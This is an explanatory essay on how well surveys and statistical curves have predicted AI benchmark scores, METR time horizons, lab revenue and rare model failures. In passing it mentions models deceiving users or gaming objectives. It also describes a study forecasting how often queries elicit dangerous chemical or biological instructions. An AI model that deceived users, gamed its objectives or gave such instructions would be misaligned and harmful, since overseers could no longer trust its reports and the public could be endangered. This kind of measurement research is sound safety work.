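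The reasons people gave for the 30% are more informative than the number. A model could get the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that new threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that models would give beginners much help, but GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard. In another study, superforecasters and biology experts had also badly underestimated how much help models could give.

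Forecasters also had to predict what OpenAI would do with its own rules. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the biological question unresolved because the new version tracked the risk differently, but they later resolved it as yes. A company's risk rating is a much less stable forecasting target than a test score because the company can redefine it mid-year.

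None of the questions covered how often models would deceive their users or game their objectives, the kinds of failure Steinhardt wanted people to measure. A good record on other questions also doesn't show whose forecasts of the gravest risks to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term catastrophe.

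### Revenue and public concern

The survey's largest proportional miss on the upside was about money. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have doubled or tripled the starting figure. Tripling the correct one would still give only $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains part of the error but not most of it. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly any respondents predicted, even though they expected a great deal from AI.

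The same forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion, though she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks. She noted that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical usefulness. On the 2019 Metaculus questions, by contrast, forecasters if anything slightly overestimated the economic indicators. Forecasters therefore seem to have no consistent bias about real-world effects that they could correct for.

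### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, closing it on 25 January. The questions cover scores, revenue and public opinion, and resolve at the end of the year. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had published her own forecasts on 14 January. One was for the longest time horizon of any model, where a time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The record was then a little under five hours, and her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. She also expected a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and then stood at 154, and annualised revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies.

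Within weeks, Cotra's time horizon forecast looked too low. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, this was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. But in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reported that AI coding had advanced faster than the project's forecasters expected, even though few people had expected more from it than they had.

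A broader panel did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May. Panellists predicted how long a task a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, which is a stricter standard than Cotra's. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by just 18 more minutes in almost eight months. The institute recruits its panel from AI scientists, economists, industry and policy, so this is some evidence that the better scores in the AI Digest survey depended on who took it.

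Cotra had also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She checked them on 13 August with help from two AI models:

| Area | About 80% likely | By August | About 20% likely | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
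| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as ones she admires | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

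AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than she expected. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check. She considered that forecast essentially beaten, though not strictly, because critics doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write a paper themselves. Progress in logistics was only about as fast as she had predicted. Overall, she judged in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

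That figure is an impression across very different tasks, and the table shows her forecasts to be more accurate than the figure suggests. If her probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. By August, two or three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones were done. She also warned that she had picked easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI.

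Her forecasts of extreme outcomes are much harder to check. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year and a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems. If neither happens, the result will match her expectations, but it would also have been the most likely result if the true chance of losing control had been 5%.

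## Can statistical models predict capabilities and failures better than people?

Statistical forecasters fit a curve to past results and extend it into the future. On the limited evidence so far, these curves predict benchmark scores a year ahead about as well as AI Digest's respondents did. They still depend on human judgement, because someone has to choose which results to fit and how far back to go. Researchers have also used this method much less to predict failures than to predict scores.

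### Why scores follow an S-curve

Scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, described this pattern with one formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

- *C* is the capability of the AI model, a single number that stands for everything it can do.
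- *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale. A model with *C* equal to *D* scores 50%.
- α is the steepness of the benchmark. It is high if the tasks are all about equally hard, and low if easy and hard tasks are mixed together.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because many models share several benchmarks, the method can also compare two models that have none in common. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This steady rise comes from the scores, since the formula contains no dates.

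Suppose the best model starts at 2.65 and improves by 0.55 a year. Its scores on three imaginary benchmarks would be:

| Benchmark | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, *D* = 3.0 | 33% | 60% | 82% | 93% |
| α = 2, *D* = 5.0 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| α = 4, *D* = 3.8 | 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% |

The last two benchmarks both start at 1%, but three years later one is at 20% and the other at 88%. Someone who has seen only the first score can't tell which will rise faster. Forecasters were in roughly this position with MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath in late 2024. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for the same reason, since hardly any model has done well on them yet.

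The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model, which is clearly false. Claude models did better than the formula implied on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while the reverse was true of Gemini models. On average, the formula still accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But that figure measures how well the curve fits the scores used to draw it, which is easier than predicting new ones.

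### A comparison with the survey

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Two predict the score directly from a model's release date or from the computing power used to train it. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, then convert it to a score using an S-curve. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

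For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical error was smallest, at 0.082 (about 8 points out of 100), when they used release date to predict PC-1 and then PC-1 to predict the score. It was 0.095 when they used Elo instead of PC-1, and 0.125 when they predicted the score directly from release date. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about accuracy a year ahead.

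In February 2025 they used the Elo method, for which more data was available, to forecast scores for January 2026. They made separate forecasts for different levels of elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. Elicitation can matter as much as a new model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple set of tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up.

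The table compares their forecasts with the AI Digest survey. The first two assume high elicitation and the RE-Bench forecast assumes low elicitation.

| Benchmark | Statistical forecast | Survey median | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve and the survey did about equally well overall. The curve was closer on two benchmarks, by one point and four points, and the survey was much closer on the third, RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is a bit unfair to the curve, because Pimpale and colleagues had results for only eight models, none with much elicitation, and warned that the forecast might be too low. On the other two benchmarks, the curve and the survey erred in the same direction, so averaging them would not have helped much.

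Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the level of a strong human solution. Their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score by the end of 2025, about a year before the central estimate but inside the interval. Because the interval spanned nearly eight years, it was likely to contain the actual date but hard to use for planning.

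### When the trend changes

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, is an updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale. It uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and rose by 14 a year among reasoning models.

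Extending the older trend to June 2026 would have predicted a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. OpenAI's o1 had already exceeded the trend's 90% uncertainty range in December 2024, when it scored 142.7 and the top of the range was about 139.

Progress appears to have sped up, but the date of the change is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration.

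Epoch AI's newer trend reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. Cotra's January forecast was 169, so here too a person's forecast was close to a straight-line extrapolation.

The pace of progress may have changed again in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a finding from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to Anthropic's AI research.

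Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public index gives some support. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5. Some of that speedup was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Growth in the best score from any lab sped up much less, from about 15 points a year to about 18. If AI research is speeding itself up, a straight-line forecast will be too low again, and we can't tell from past data by how much.

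### METR's time horizon

A capability score of 162 means little to most people, so METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits another S-curve to the results, with task length in place of difficulty:

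log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task, *t* is the time a person needs, *a* depends on the agent's ability, and *b* is the penalty for each doubling of *t*. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and *b* is 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the model completes it about 23% of the time. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a gap of about that size between the 50% and 80% horizons.

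The same paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extrapolating that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence that she raised her January forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. Two weeks later, METR estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023, which would turn five hours into about 35 hours within a year. The long-run trend would have done even worse than Cotra's forecast. Fitting only the recent data would have beaten both, but a forecaster would have had to judge that the recent data were the right ones to use.

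By this time METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

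The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A trend fitted to coding tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well models do work such as choosing a research direction.

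The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unsupervised. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do half of every kind of two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

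*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper fitted a curve that allowed for this, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's. The paper also noted that 29% of the tasks had no valid measured human time, so METR had used an expert's estimate.

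In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. That is tolerable for a rough forecast of when models will reach a certain level, but a serious problem for a rule that applies at exactly 16 hours. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the trend.

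### Missing data

A forecaster might prefer to predict capability from training compute, since companies plan their computing power years ahead. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to build such a forecast and found that the public data would not support it. Of 62 AI systems in the audit, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. Companies with closed models mostly don't disclose their compute, and METR's chart had no readings for the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

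The results also depended heavily on METR, whose time horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). If its tasks or scoring have a flaw, all 52 results may share it, so they are not independent evidence. Costa selected the systems partly for this analysis and did not try to list every one, so a full census would give different percentages. But the gap in compute data is unlikely to close, because none of the closed 2026 models in the audit had an estimate.

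Changes to benchmarks can also distort forecasts. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both the old and new versions of its task set. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a forecaster who joined the two series would mistake some of this difference for faster progress. Seven systems are also too few to estimate the conversion precisely. Costa estimated that detecting a 10% distortion would require about 31 systems.

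### Forecasting failures

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may send it billions. If each query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching the problem, but at least one failure is almost certain after a million queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict rare failures from a small test in which none occur. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that query with the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they examine how those highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

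In a simplified example, the worst query in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of working, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a 0.2% chance, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or a 1.7% chance. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

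They tested it on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of up to 90,000 queries was to elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

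A factor of ten is a large margin, but a developer who learns that a failure will probably appear within the first 100,000 queries can fix it before release. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send, which won't be true of attackers who learn from failed attempts. The method also forecasts how one existing model will behave with more use, not how often the next model will fail. Steinhardt's fourth rung, a curve relating a failure to model size, is a different and harder problem.

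Trends measured on smaller models can reverse in larger ones. Research on inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse at a task, gives examples. A public contest in 2022 and 2023 collected eleven such tasks. Jason Wei and colleagues then tested versions of PaLM on them, the largest of which Google had trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance fell as models grew and then began to rise again on six of the tasks, and kept falling on only four.

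In one task, models had to say whether a bet had been worth taking. Larger models more often based their answers on whether the bet had won, ignoring the odds. GPT-4 then got almost every question right, although extending that trend would have predicted a very low score.
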